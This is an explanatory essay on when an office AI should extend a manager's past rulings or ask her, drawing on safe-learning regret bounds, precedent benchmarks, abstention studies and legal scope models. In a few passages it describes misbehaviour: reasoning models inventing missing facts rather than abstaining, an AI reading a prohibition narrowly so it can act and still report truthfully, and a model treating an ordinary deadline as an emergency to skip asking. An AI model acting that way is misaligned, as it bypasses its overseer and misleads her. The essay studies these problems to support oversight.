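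This condition isn't enough by itself. Plaut and his co-authors prove in Theorem 4.1 that if the AI asks questions on a vanishing share of its steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case, the AI is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the range of possible cases into many small sections and gives each its own correct action, unrelated to its neighbours'. The AI can't use an answer from one section in the next, so it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action adds little risk, because L limits how far safety can fall within a small section, but the risk accumulates over many cases. With a million cases, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, each wrong action adds 0.000025 to the chance of catastrophe, on average. If the AI has asked in 1,000 of the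 sections, it acts wrongly in about 45% of cases, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million is about one in 77,000.

Few real overseers are so erratic, so the researchers also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the family's policies can sort in every possible way. The family "delete whatever nobody has opened for N years" has a VC dimension of 1. Some values of N delete a given folder and others keep it, but no value deletes a folder while keeping one that has gone unopened for longer. With this measure, the researchers must also assume that the cases don't cluster too tightly. They don't need that assumption if they use a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

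Under these assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works. It keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. At random intervals it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of every policy that would have answered differently. At other times it picks a policy from the list, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that policy recommends. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier case in which the mentor chose that same action. If that case is too far away, it asks the mentor instead. The random questions keep wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Before the office AI deletes a folder without asking, it has to find a similar one that the manager agreed to delete, and a similar folder that she told it to keep doesn't count.

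### A million folders

Under the guarantee, if n features describe each case, the number of questions over T steps grows no faster than T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, that gives about 100,000 questions with one feature (a power of 5/6) and about 530,000 with five (21/22). An office AI that took 1,000 actions a day would reach a million steps in 1,000 days. At two minutes a question, its manager would spend more than three hours a day answering questions if cases had one feature and nearly eighteen if they had five.

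The theorem shows that about this many questions are enough, but not whether a better method could use fewer. The figures don't overstate the number this algorithm uses, because its random questions alone come to 100,000 and 530,000.

With one feature, the algorithm asks at random on 10% of steps, while the distance check adds only about 10,000 questions. The check is still strict. Suppose the feature is how long a folder has gone unopened, from zero to ten years. The AI may delete a folder without asking only if its time is within about nine hours of the time for some folder the manager approved. Even so, most of the manager's work is random spot checks on folders that may be familiar. The algorithm shows that an AI can become safe and largely self-sufficient in the long run, but it doesn't ask only about differences that matter.

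The safety guarantee also needs a very long run. Regret falls at least as fast as T to the power −1/(2n + 1), again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps and five features, that is 0.28. Multiplying by the omitted logarithm (13.8 for a million) gives a figure above 1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing at that length, though the AI might still do well.

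*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method that requires fewer questions. The table gives the main terms of both pairs of bounds for a million steps, without constants and logarithms.

| | Questions, one feature | Questions, five features | Added risk, one feature | Added risk, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
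| 2024 algorithm | 100,000 | 530,000 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 2025 algorithm | 32,000 | 320,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The newer algorithm asks about a third as many questions with one feature and three-fifths as many with five, but its bound on risk is slightly weaker.

The larger advance is that the 2025 model covers actions with lasting effects. The earlier model compared the AI with the mentor on the same series of cases. In the 2025 model, each action influences which situation comes next, nobody resets the system, and the AI has to do useful work as well as avoid disaster. The researchers start the AI and the mentor in the same situation and compare the total reward each one earns. If the AI deletes the archive's index on Monday, it has to work without one on Tuesday, and any reward it loses as a result counts as part of its shortfall, because the manager would still have her index. Plaut and colleagues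 prove that the AI's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero as T grows.

Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so an AI with enough time could ask about every one. The follow-up allows infinitely many, which suits an office where no two folders are quite alike. It says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of distance.

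### One fact away

That measure is the weak point of the distance test. Plaut and colleagues discuss two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm. They probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, a scale based on size alone would place two very different cases close together. The researchers reply that a better description of the cases would place them far apart, and that the AI doesn't need the full description, only some way of detecting unfamiliar cases. But any such detector must already be sensitive to the jump at 3 mm.

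The office list of eight factors shows the difficulty. If the distance between two folders is the number of factors on which they differ, eight kinds of folder are one step from the folder she approved on Monday. One is under legal hold, and the AI must not delete it. Two others are better candidates for deletion than Monday's folder, one because no client can still sue over the project and the other because it contains no client letters.

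If the AI asks about every difference, it asks the manager unnecessarily about two folders that are easier cases than Monday's, but allowing even one difference means deleting the folder under legal hold. No threshold avoids both mistakes, because the number of differences doesn't show whether each one helps or hurts the case for deletion. The result model, the narrowest of the formal readings, gets all three folders right because it records which side each factor favours.

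A designer could give legal hold more weight than the other factors in the distance measure. Suppose deleting Monday's folder was perfectly safe and deleting the same folder under legal hold would certainly be a catastrophe. Local generalization then requires the two folders to be at least 1/L apart. But a designer who knows to separate them already knows that legal holds matter, and could have told the AI to ask about them. The distance test is more useful for strange folders that differ in many ways at once, because nobody has to know in advance which difference is dangerous. It is least useful when a single added fact reverses the verdict, and lawyers often distinguish cases on single facts.

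### Asking when the readings disagree

The disagreement test goes back to a 2008 paper by Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh on what they called "knows what it knows" learning. Their learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and a good learner rarely has to say it. The simplest method keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far and predicts only when they all agree. After each "I don't know", the learner receives the true answer, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

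One of their examples is a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them, but the owner doesn't know which two they are. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. An owner predicting which groups will fight has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times, even though ten people can form 1,024 different groups.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, took up the idea in a 2016 research agenda under the name *inductive ambiguity identification*. It called for systems that detect when their training data don't settle a new case and then tell someone. It also proposed *conservative concepts*, categories that include only things close to the known examples. A conservative concept of "folder I may delete" would cover Monday's folder and a few very similar ones.

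An AI using a conservative concept doesn't need to ask any questions, since it can leave alone anything the concept doesn't cover. This works well for old folders, because storage is cheap, but poorly where doing nothing also causes harm. The disagreement test suits those cases better because the AI asks and gets an answer.

Neither the 2008 paper nor the agenda dealt with an AI that reuses an overseer's rulings, but the office example needs only one more assumption, which is that the manager follows a simple kind of rule. Under this rule, certain factors for deletion must be present, and certain factors against deletion veto it. Each of the eight factors either matters to her or doesn't, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules she might have. Monday's folder contained client letters, and a client could still sue over it. By approving its deletion, she ruled out every rule that requires expired claims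 or forbids deleting client letters, which leaves 64.

Only four kinds of folder can be deleted under all 64 rules, the same four that the result model settles. The strictest rule is still on the list, so the AI can delete only what that rule permits. On the first day, the disagreement test produces as many questions as a narrow reading does.

Wednesday's folder matches Monday's except that it has a legal hold. 32 of the rules allow deleting it and 32 require keeping it, so the AI asks, and the manager says not to delete it. All the remaining rules forbid deleting a folder with a legal hold, so the AI can keep all 128 kinds of folder that have one without asking again. Under the result model, her refusal would have settled only 32 kinds.

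Six factors were still in doubt after Monday. If the AI could choose six folders, one for each factor, that differed from Monday's only in that factor, it could work out from her answers what to do with all 256 kinds. But real folders rarely differ in only one factor. If she refuses one that is both linked to another project and wanted by a colleague, the AI can't tell which fact led her to refuse. It might have to ask as many as 63 questions before only one possible rule was left.

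### When every reading is wrong

These savings depend on the manager's real rule being on the list. Suppose she doesn't mind losing client letters as long as a copy exists. Monday's folder contained letters and had a copy, so she said yes, and the AI concluded that letters never matter to her. The following week she approved deleting some old drafts that had no copy and included no letters, and the AI concluded that she doesn't require a copy either.

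Then the AI finds client letters with no backup, in a folder that her team made and nobody has opened for years. None of the listed vetoes applies, so every remaining rule permits deletion, and the AI deletes the letters without asking. It never considered her actual rule, because every rule it considered treated each factor as mattering always or never, and letters matter to her only when they have no backup.

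Agreement among the readings is therefore only as reliable as the list of readings. Plaut, Zhu and Russell raise a similar concern about Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to a set of possible models of the world and need that set to include the true model or something close to it. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family, but their algorithm checks how far a new case is from earlier ones too. In this example, a check that treated any difference as unfamiliar would have saved the letters, because the folder differed by one factor from each folder she had approved and no ruling covered that combination.

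A longer list of readings also makes this error less likely, but the readings will disagree more often. At the extreme, the list could include every possible way of sorting the 256 kinds of folder into "delete" and "keep". The AI would then learn nothing about one kind from a ruling on another, so it would have to ask about every kind the manager had not yet ruled on. The designer has to guess how complicated the manager's views are, and if the list is too simple, the AI will make confident mistakes.

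Combining the tests doesn't solve the problem of unlisted facts. For example, a legal hold that nobody recorded wouldn't add to the distance between the cases or appear in any reading.

### Reusing decisions about Reddit comments

Language models might avoid some of these problems because they can read the whole folder instead of a list of eight facts. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), which first appeared in 2023, is an early test of models that follow precedents. Chen and Zhang asked models to decide whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and to rate how toxic social media posts would seem to two groups of people.

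For each new item, their system retrieved the 15 past cases with the most similar text. A language model then marked each one as a precedent or as "doesn't apply", and the selected precedents determined the final decision. For comparison, other models received the written guidelines instead. In four of the five groups, the models using past cases matched the recorded decisions 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more often. People who went through a similar process gained 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four groups. Neither gain was statistically significant in the fifth, a Reddit community where users ask whether they behaved badly.

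For most of the groups, choosing the relevant past decisions and treating them as binding worked better than using them as background. The human participants also gave their own verdicts after looking at the past cases, and in the four successful groups those verdicts were not significantly better than the verdicts of people who had used written rules. The fifth group was again the exception, with participants' own verdicts doing 20 points better than the rules.

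Similarity alone was a less reliable guide. When the researchers simulated a system that retrieved only one or three cases, accuracy became unpredictable, and sometimes none of the retrieved cases supported the right decision. An AI with an overseer should ask at that point, but this system had to decide every item itself. The models are also old, so the experiment is better evidence that rulings can guide a model than of how well today's models follow them.

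### Listing the differences and weighing them

An AI that applies either test well has to do more than notice differences. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested the skills involved separately, using the same catalogue of trade-secret factors that Bench-Capon used. They gave models pairs of cases, each with four factors, and set three tasks of increasing difficulty, with 253 pairs per task.

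In the easiest task, models had to list every difference between a precedent and a new case that might make the precedent a poor guide. A difference counted if the precedent's winner had a strength that was missing from the new case, or if the new case had a weakness that the winner didn't have. Every model got every pair of cases right.

In the middle task, the model had to say whether a particular difference could be emphasized or downplayed. Suppose Monday's folder was in the archive and a new folder isn't. The difference is serious if no other copy exists, but it hardly matters if the client holds one, since the firm could still recover the files. Among the models trained to reason at length before answering, accuracy ranged from 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for GPT-5.

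The hardest task was to find all the *significant* differences, those that one side could emphasize and the other couldn't downplay. The best reasoning model found exactly the right set for 34% of the pairs, and the worst did so for 11%. A model without reasoning training never found the right set.

This pattern is a problem for an AI that should ask only about differences that matter. Given a list of factors, these models could apply the narrow reading without error, because it requires only the first skill. But they struggled to judge which differences matter, and they would need that judgment to skip unnecessary questions.

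The figures may exaggerate the weakness, however. An answer scored zero if it included one difference too many or too few. The correct answers also came from applying fixed rules to a diagram of how the factors support broader legal questions. In one case the researchers examined, a model went wrong because it overlooked a path through the diagram, which is closer to a bookkeeping error than to poor legal judgment. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may do much better.

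The researchers calculated the correct answers with an ordinary computer program. A firm with a list of factors and a diagram of what each one is for could use such a program, instead of a language model, to find the significant differences. The language model would only have to read the folder and identify the factors.

There is some evidence that models can do this part. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, found that a simple classifier could detect each of the 26 trade-secret factors almost perfectly from the internal activity of three small models. But a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did nearly as well. Another model wrote the test passages, which were two to four sentences long and each illustrated one main factor. Real disputes mix several factors, and real folders under a legal hold aren't labeled with a standard phrase.

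In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 used about 45% more reasoning text on the middle task when its answer was wrong than when it was right. An AI could treat unusually long reasoning about a folder as another reason to ask. The researchers did not test this, though, and a hard case may need long reasoning even when the answer is right.

Work on real court opinions is more encouraging, but it tests whether a model can recognise that a judge has distinguished an earlier case. This is much easier than working out whether to distinguish it, because the judge usually explains the decision. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, gave models passages in which a court discusses an earlier case and asked how the court had treated it. The best model chose correctly among five broad categories for 79.1% of 239 citations. For 156 of them, "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable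 answer, so a program that always gave it would have scored about 65%. The best model was right 95% of the time when it gave that answer, but it missed a fifth of the cases where the answer applied.

### Does the model stop when nothing fits?

An AI that can tell when no ruling applies still has to act on that by asking. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that nobody could properly answer as written. One question gave a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asked how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. The benchmark combined 20 sets of such questions and mixed in answerable ones so that a model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

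Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them abstain 24% less often, on average, when they should have abstained. Their reasoning often included doubts, but they then invented the missing information and gave a firm answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models similarly fail to say that a problem has no solution even when they register this internally.

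This suggests that part of the problem is how models act on uncertainty, which a designer may be able to change. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention, though they don't think it cures the underlying weakness. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) tests newer models on a task much closer to the office AI's problem. It uses passages from American court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each passage omits the judge's description of what that case decided, and the model has to choose the missing description from five candidates. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct description with one from a different case and made "none of these" the right answer. These passages are like a folder for which the AI has several old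 rulings on file, none of which fits.

He compared six ordinary language models with four *decision models*, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. When no candidate was right, the ordinary models still picked one between 38% of the time (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% of the time (GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the group). The decision models did so 30% to 61% of the time. The replacements were no closer in wording to the correct description than the usual wrong options, so especially good decoys don't explain the errors.

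Demir used small or inexpensive models, limited those that could reason to very little reasoning, and let them reply only with the letter of an option. A leading model with time to think might do better, although the *AbstentionBench* results are a reason not to assume so. The test was also easier than office work in one respect, because it always offered "none of these" as an option, whereas an AI tidying folders has to think of stopping without being offered the choice.

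He also tried a practical version of the disagreement test that compared two models instead of two readings. The system accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model chose the same one, and otherwise sent the passage to a person. This halved Gemini's wrong citations. The improvement depends on the models making different mistakes, and similar models often make the same ones. One passage was about a court's refusal to introduce a remedy that only looked better in hindsight. All six ordinary models chose the same wrong case, which concerned a remedy that someone had failed to pursue in time, while three of the four decision models correctly answered "none of these". An AI that consulted six similar models about a folder might get the same wrong answer from all of them and mistakenly treat it as certain.

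Caution had a drawback here too. Jev, the most cautious decision model, answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages that did have a correct option, compared with under 8% for every ordinary model. Suppose an office AI considered 1,000 folders and had no suitable ruling for 314 of them, the same proportion as in Demir's test. At Jev's rates, it would apply an unsuitable ruling to about 95 folders and ask unnecessarily about roughly 180 that an existing ruling settled. At Gemini's rates, it would apply an unsuitable ruling to about 119 folders and ask unnecessarily about 55 at most. The more cautious AI would make about 24 fewer misapplications, but it would ask at least five more unnecessary questions for each one it avoided.

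## When is a narrow reading safer, and when a broad one?

At the rates in Demir's test, the more cautious office AI asks at least five extra questions for each misapplication it avoids. If each question costs the firm $5, avoiding one misapplication costs about $26. The firm would pay this to save the only copy of a client's contracts, but not to save a duplicate of an old lunch menu. Which reading is safer therefore depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

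### A limit on doubt

Let u be the chance that a ruling doesn't fit the new case, meaning that the manager would decide it differently if she looked properly. Let H be the harm if the AI misapplies the ruling, c the cost of asking her, and r the chance that her fresh answer is wrong. Extending the old ruling costs uH on average. Asking costs c every time, plus an average of rH because she sometimes gets it wrong. The AI should therefore extend the ruling when

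uH < c + rH.

Dividing by H gives a limit on u of c/H + r. Two minutes of a manager's time at 150 dollars an hour costs 5 dollars, so the table uses c = 5.

| Harm from a misapplication, in dollars | Limit on u if she is never wrong | Limit on u if she is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 5% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 1.005% |

A broad reader treats every case as if it were in the top row, and a narrow reader treats every case as if it were in the bottom row. Neither approach is safer in advance under the inequality, which fits Sunstein's view that each choice needs a fresh inquiry.

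The right-hand column never falls below 1%, because asking can't make the outcome more reliable than the person who answers. If the AI's doubt is 1% and a mistake would do 100,000 dollars of harm, extending the ruling costs 1,000 dollars on average and asking costs 1,005. Both are far more than clearing some disk space is worth. The AI could instead leave the folder alone, which would cost the firm at most a dollar if that is the price of storage. The choice between extending and asking matters more when doing nothing is expensive, as with an invoice due today.

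Some of the manager's mistakes also do less harm than others. If she wrongly refuses a deletion, the firm only pays for some storage. The inequality treats all her mistakes as equally harmful, so rH overstates the drawback of asking a manager who tends to say no. A tired manager tends to say yes. If she approves everything without looking, her answer is wrong exactly when the old ruling doesn't fit, so r equals u and asking her takes time without reducing harm.

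Suppose she catches a share q of the misapplications put to her and never refuses wrongly. The limit on u is then c/(qH). Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the planted commands after fifty prompts. At that rate, the limit is 100% for a 100-dollar harm, so asking isn't worthwhile. For a 100,000-dollar harm the limit is 0.1%, and asking is still worthwhile.

Engineers worked out the core of this rule for machines that sort images and signals. Under the optimal rule in Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, such a machine declines to classify an item whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold, which depends on how harmful an error is relative to declining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this approach, which minimizes expected loss. When r is zero, the office AI's rule is the same as Chow's, with deferral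 in place of declining. The r term is added to account for overseers' mistakes.

Chow also found that engineers can calculate a machine's error rate from how often it declines at each threshold. Suppose that, on its 1,000 daily actions, the AI would ask 300 questions with a limit of 1% and 50 with a limit of 5%. The 250 actions it would ask about only at the lower limit have a u between 1% and 5%, so raising the limit to 5% saves 250 questions a day and adds between 2.5 and 12.5 misapplications. The firm saves 1,250 dollars a day and, if each misapplication costs 100 dollars, loses between 250 and 1,250. The designer can calculate this before anyone checks a deletion, provided the AI's estimates of u are accurate.

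### Can anyone trust the AI's estimate?

The AI produces those estimates itself. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain mistakes. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of item and reports better results on remote-sensing images. If the office AI tends to be overconfident about contracts but not about drafts, the firm could similarly set a stricter limit for contracts.

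Overconfidence can cost far more than excessive doubt. An AI that overestimates u wastes 5 dollars on each needless question. But if it estimates u at 0.004% for a folder worth 100,000 dollars, just under the 0.005% limit for asking, it deletes the folder without asking. If the true figure is 1%, the AI saves 5 dollars but loses 1,000 dollars on average. So even an AI that overestimates u as often as it underestimates it would do better to ask more often when the stakes are high.

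Tiny probabilities, such as a reported u of 0.004%, are also almost impossible for the firm to check. To be 95% confident that the AI misapplies fewer than 5% of the rulings it extends, the manager has to review about 60 of those cases and find no mistakes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.005%, she has to review about 60,000, which would take 2,000 hours at two minutes each.

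A designer could forbid the AI to use a value of u lower than its record supports. After 60 clean reviews, the lowest value it could use would be 5%. If the manager's answers were always right, the AI would then have to ask whenever a mistake might cost more than 100 dollars. For valuable folders, this works much like a narrow reading, but the restriction comes from the AI's short record and can loosen as the record grows.

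### When a narrow reading frees the AI

Reading a permission narrowly restrains an AI, but reading a prohibition narrowly can leave it freer to act. The effect depends on the AI's *default*, which is what it does when no ruling covers a case. The table shows how an AI treats a new case that resembles an old one but doesn't closely match it.

| Ruling and reading | Default: ask | Default: refrain | Default: act |
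|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, read narrowly | Asks | Refrains | Acts |
| Permission, read broadly | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Prohibition, read narrowly | Asks | Refrains | Acts |
| Prohibition, read broadly | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |

The two narrow rows are identical because an AI that reads the manager's earlier answer narrowly follows its default, whether that answer was yes or no. Whether such an AI is cautious therefore depends on its default.

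For example, on the result model, the manager's refusal to delete Wednesday's folder leaves open 96 of the 128 kinds of folder with a legal hold. If the AI acts by default when a ruling leaves a case open, it would delete folders of all 96 kinds and could truthfully report that it had read her ruling narrowly.

Few designers would choose that default for deletions, but it can arise by accident. Someone who only lists what an assistant must not do has more or less told it to act on everything else. Similarly, people may generally do what no law forbids, and courts often read criminal prohibitions narrowly so that nobody goes to prison for something the law didn't clearly ban. Reading bans narrowly protects people's freedom from the state, but the office AI is using the manager's authority over her own files, so that reason doesn't apply.

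One response is to read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. An AI that does this never acts on a guess about what the manager meant, unless its default is to act. The inequality often gives the same result without a special principle. Suppose the manager has refused to delete some old drafts, and the AI wonders whether her refusal covers another set. If it wrongly extends the refusal, the firm stores a few files it didn't need, so H is perhaps 2 dollars. Asking costs 5 dollars, which is more than the mistake would, so the AI should keep the files without asking. If it wrongly extends a permission, the firm may lose the files for good, so H is much larger and the limit on u is much lower.

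This pattern holds only while inaction does little harm. Suppose the manager has told the AI not to write to a client at weekends, and on Saturday the AI discovers that the client's deadline for filing an appeal is Sunday night. Reading the prohibition broadly could now make the client miss the deadline, so the AI should ask the manager at once. Inaction can also do harm when the AI reads an instruction to act too narrowly. If the manager tells it to send clients a receipt after each payment, and it reads this as covering only bank transfers, it excuses itself from sending receipts to clients who pay by card.

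When an AI reads a prohibition too broadly, its mistakes also tend to go unnoticed. Someone may come looking for a folder the AI wrongly deleted, but if it extends one refusal to half the archive and keeps files it should have deleted, the manager may learn of it only when the storage bill arrives. When asking takes little effort, an AI that reads the prohibition narrowly and then asks about similar cases will find out how far she meant it to go.

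### Frequent questions

Sunstein's conditions for a wide ruling, such as frequent questions and plenty of experience, affect different terms in the inequality. On frequency, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, where lawmakers work out what the law requires before people act, from standards, where a court does so afterwards. Rules usually take more work to make and standards take more work to apply, so rules become more attractive the more often a question comes up.

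If the manager spends 30 minutes writing a general ruling about old folders, the ruling must replace 15 two-minute questions to save that much time. That takes three weeks if the question comes up every working day, but seven and a half years if it comes up twice a year, and by then the firm may have replaced its filing system.

Kaplow distinguishes the timing of a rule from its level of detail. The manager can use her half-hour to write either one simple sentence or a ruling with exceptions for legal holds, linked files and missing copies. Both are general and come before the cases they govern, but the simple one will give the wrong result more often.

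Her half-hour costs 75 dollars and each question she avoids saves 5, so a general ruling that made no errors would pay for itself after 15 cases. If the ruling gives the wrong result in 1% of cases, and each error does 100 dollars of harm, the average saving falls to 4 dollars per case and the ruling pays for itself after 19 cases. If it gives the wrong result in 5% of cases, the errors cancel the whole saving. The ruling then never pays for itself, however many cases it covers, because the harm from errors grows as fast as the savings.

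Reading a single yes broadly saves the half-hour, but if the AI has misunderstood the manager, it repeats the same mistake every time. Suppose it finds sixty similar folders overnight, and each wrong deletion costs 100 dollars. One misunderstanding could then cost 6,000 dollars, while a single question about the whole group still costs 5. The limit on u drops from 5% to about 0.08%. When a question comes up often, the AI therefore has a strong reason to ask once about the whole group rather than read the first answer broadly.

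How much the cases vary also matters. In *Scope and precedent*, Clark (2015) models a supreme court choosing between a precise ruling tied closely to one set of facts and a vaguer one based on a principle. He compares two 2011 Supreme Court decisions on when people can sue as a group. *Halliburton* decided whether investors must prove that a company's conduct caused their losses before they can sue together. The ruling was clear for investors in that position but gave little guidance for cases about any other kind of proof. *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* held that the company's female employees didn't have enough in common to sue as one group. That principle could apply to any group lawsuit, but lawyers can argue about what counts as enough in common even in a nearly identical case.

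Here is an example of what this means for the manager, using invented numbers. Suppose a precise ruling leads to mistakes in 1% of cases very similar to the original and 40% of the rest, while a vague principle leads to mistakes in 8% of both. A lower court has to decide every case that reaches it. If half its cases are unlike the original, the precise ruling leads to mistakes in 20.5% of all its cases, compared with 8% for the principle.

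The office AI can instead ask about the unfamiliar half of its cases. If each mistake does 100 dollars of harm, the precise ruling costs an average of 1 dollar in errors for a familiar case and 5 dollars for a question about an unfamiliar one. The overall average is 3 dollars per case, compared with 8 dollars for the principle. Clark's reason for breadth is therefore weaker for an AI with someone to ask. It holds again if asking becomes expensive, since at 20 dollars a question the precise ruling would average 10.50 dollars per case.

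### What experience can support

Each time the manager gives the same answer in a similar case, the AI has less reason to doubt it. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if n similar cases have all gone the same way, the chance that the next one goes the other way is about 1 in n + 2. After one approval it is 1 in 3, and after eighteen it is 1 in 20, or 5%. That is the table's limit for a 100-dollar harm, so a broad reading becomes reasonable at that point. For a 100,000-dollar harm, the manager would have to approve 19,998 folders in a row. Repeated approvals can therefore justify a broad reading of permissions for everyday deletions but not for the most valuable files.

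Laplace's rule assumes that past cases are a fair sample of future ones. *Trouble with Cases* argues that this assumption fails in court, because the disputes that get there aren't typical of the problems a general rule will have to cover. Even a perfectly decided lawsuit can therefore be a misleading basis for broad policy.

The AI's collection of rulings has the same flaw, since it contains only the cases the AI chose to ask about. If the AI asked about doubtful folders and the manager refused 30% of them, that would not mean she would refuse 30% of all folders. If it asked only about folders belonging to her own team, eighty approvals would be weak evidence of how she would rule on anyone else's folders.

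*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) gives a more detailed account of how experience reduces doubt. In its model, cases lie along a line according to their facts. Each case has a correct legal outcome, but the outcomes rise and fall along the line like a random walk, so judges can't predict them exactly. A higher court's decision reveals the outcome at one point. Lower courts then estimate outcomes between two decided cases by drawing a straight line between them, and outcomes beyond the last decided case by extending the general trend.

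Suppose the line shows how long a folder has gone unopened, and the manager has ruled on folders at two years and six years. For a folder at four years, midway between her rulings, the model's uncertainty, measured as variance, is (2 × 2)/4 = 1 unit. For one at ten years, four years past the last ruling, it is 4 units. The variance has a maximum between two rulings but grows without limit outside their range. The AI can therefore be more confident when it decides a case between old rulings than when it extends them beyond that range.

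But a court can be uncertain about a case and still be confident of the answer. Callander and Clark imagine police using a powerful device to see inside a home. A court may not know exactly how intrusive this is, yet be sure that it is too intrusive. The ten-year folder may be similar. The AI knows less about it than about the four-year folder, but the general trend makes deletion more likely to be right.

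Callander and Clark also assume that a mistake in an obvious case does more harm than a mistake in a close call. On that assumption, we can calculate how much a court gains by hearing a case instead of relying on its best guess. When the expected outcome lies on the border between the two verdicts, the guess is wrong half the time and the gain is 0.80 standard deviations of the outcome. At one standard deviation from the border, the guess is wrong 16% of the time and the gain is 0.17. At two standard deviations, the guess is wrong about 2% of the time and the gain is 0.02. The gain falls faster than the chance of error because most of the remaining mistakes are in close cases, where they do less harm.

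This gives the office AI a reason to save its questions for cases where the manager could plausibly say no, even if other cases are stranger. The model works well for differences of degree, such as a folder's age, but badly for a legal hold, which turns a clear yes into a clear no. Mistakes about legal holds may be rare, but they are far from what the manager would want.

### Undoing a mistake

The easiest way to make a broad reading safer is often to reduce H, the cost of a mistake. If the archive holds a copy that someone can restore in ten minutes, a wrong deletion costs about 25 dollars, and the AI can extend a ruling with up to a 20% chance of being wrong. If there is no copy and the files are worth 10,000 dollars, the limit is 0.05%. A backup also makes the manager more likely to approve the deletion, so it reduces both the chance of misjudging her wishes and the cost of doing so.

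Sunstein links the small, reversible steps he recommends to the way common-law courts build the law one case at a time. An AI can often make its own steps reversible, for example by moving a folder to a holding area for thirty days instead of deleting it.

How much this helps depends on how many wrong removals people notice in time. Suppose colleagues would spot 90% of them within the thirty days, at a cost of 25 dollars each, and the rest would become permanent losses of 10,000 dollars each. The average harm falls to about 1,020 dollars, and the limit on u rises tenfold, from 0.05% to about 0.5%. That is still far below 20%, because the unnoticed 10% account for nearly all the remaining harm. Keeping folders for longer, or telling their owners about the move, would help more than making restoration faster.

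Some actions have no reversible version. For example, the AI can't take back a client's file once it has emailed it to the wrong person. Before taking such an action, the AI can reduce its doubt or ask, and a narrow reading of past permissions is usually safer.

### When waiting does the damage

So far c has included only two minutes of the manager's attention, but it also includes any harm that occurs while the AI waits. Suppose that last month the manager let the AI disconnect an infected laptop from the network. Now, at three in the morning, malware is encrypting files on the firm's main server. Waking her would take twenty minutes, during which the firm would lose files worth $20,000. Disconnecting the server would interrupt some overnight work and cost the firm $2,000.

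Last month's permission, read narrowly, covers laptops but not servers. But even if the manager were certain to object, extending it to the server would cost 2,000 dollars, a tenth of the cost of waiting. The AI should therefore disconnect the server and call her immediately afterwards. Once the attack is contained, it can wait for her answer before doing anything else.

The answer is different if the emergency measure is permanent. If wrongly wiping the server would cost 100,000 dollars, the limit on u for that step would be 20%. One ruling about a laptop can't reduce the AI's doubt to that level. An emergency therefore justifies a broad reading mainly for steps that people can reverse, and an AI should look for such a step before it considers a permanent one.

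Overestimating c and underestimating u both lead the AI to act without asking. A model that has learned to push on with its work could treat an ordinary deadline as an emergency. The manager can limit this by deciding in advance which events count as emergencies and what the AI may do in each.

### Why ignorance might favour a broad ruling

Fox and Vanberg (2014), in *Narrow versus broad judicial decisions*, challenge the argument that judges should rule narrowly because they can't foresee later cases. They point out that rulings help determine which cases come later, because rulings affect the policies that governments adopt, and people may then challenge those policies before the same court. They use a simple model of this process to show that judges' limited knowledge can itself give them an incentive to rule broadly.

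A broad ruling might be a mistake, but it can produce more informative cases than a narrow one. Suppose a city bans marches of more than 50 people, and a court strikes the ban down. If the court says only that 50 is too low, the city may try 60, and the judges will learn almost nothing from the next case. If the court rules out all numerical limits, the city has to try something different, perhaps a limit on noise, and the judges can see how that works.

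Parameswaran (2018) sets out a related model in more detail in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*. A court deals with a series of firms whose production causes a nuisance to the public. It doesn't know how harmful the nuisance is, but it learns more from each case. Firms found liable pay compensation, so each firm chooses its output with the existing law in mind.

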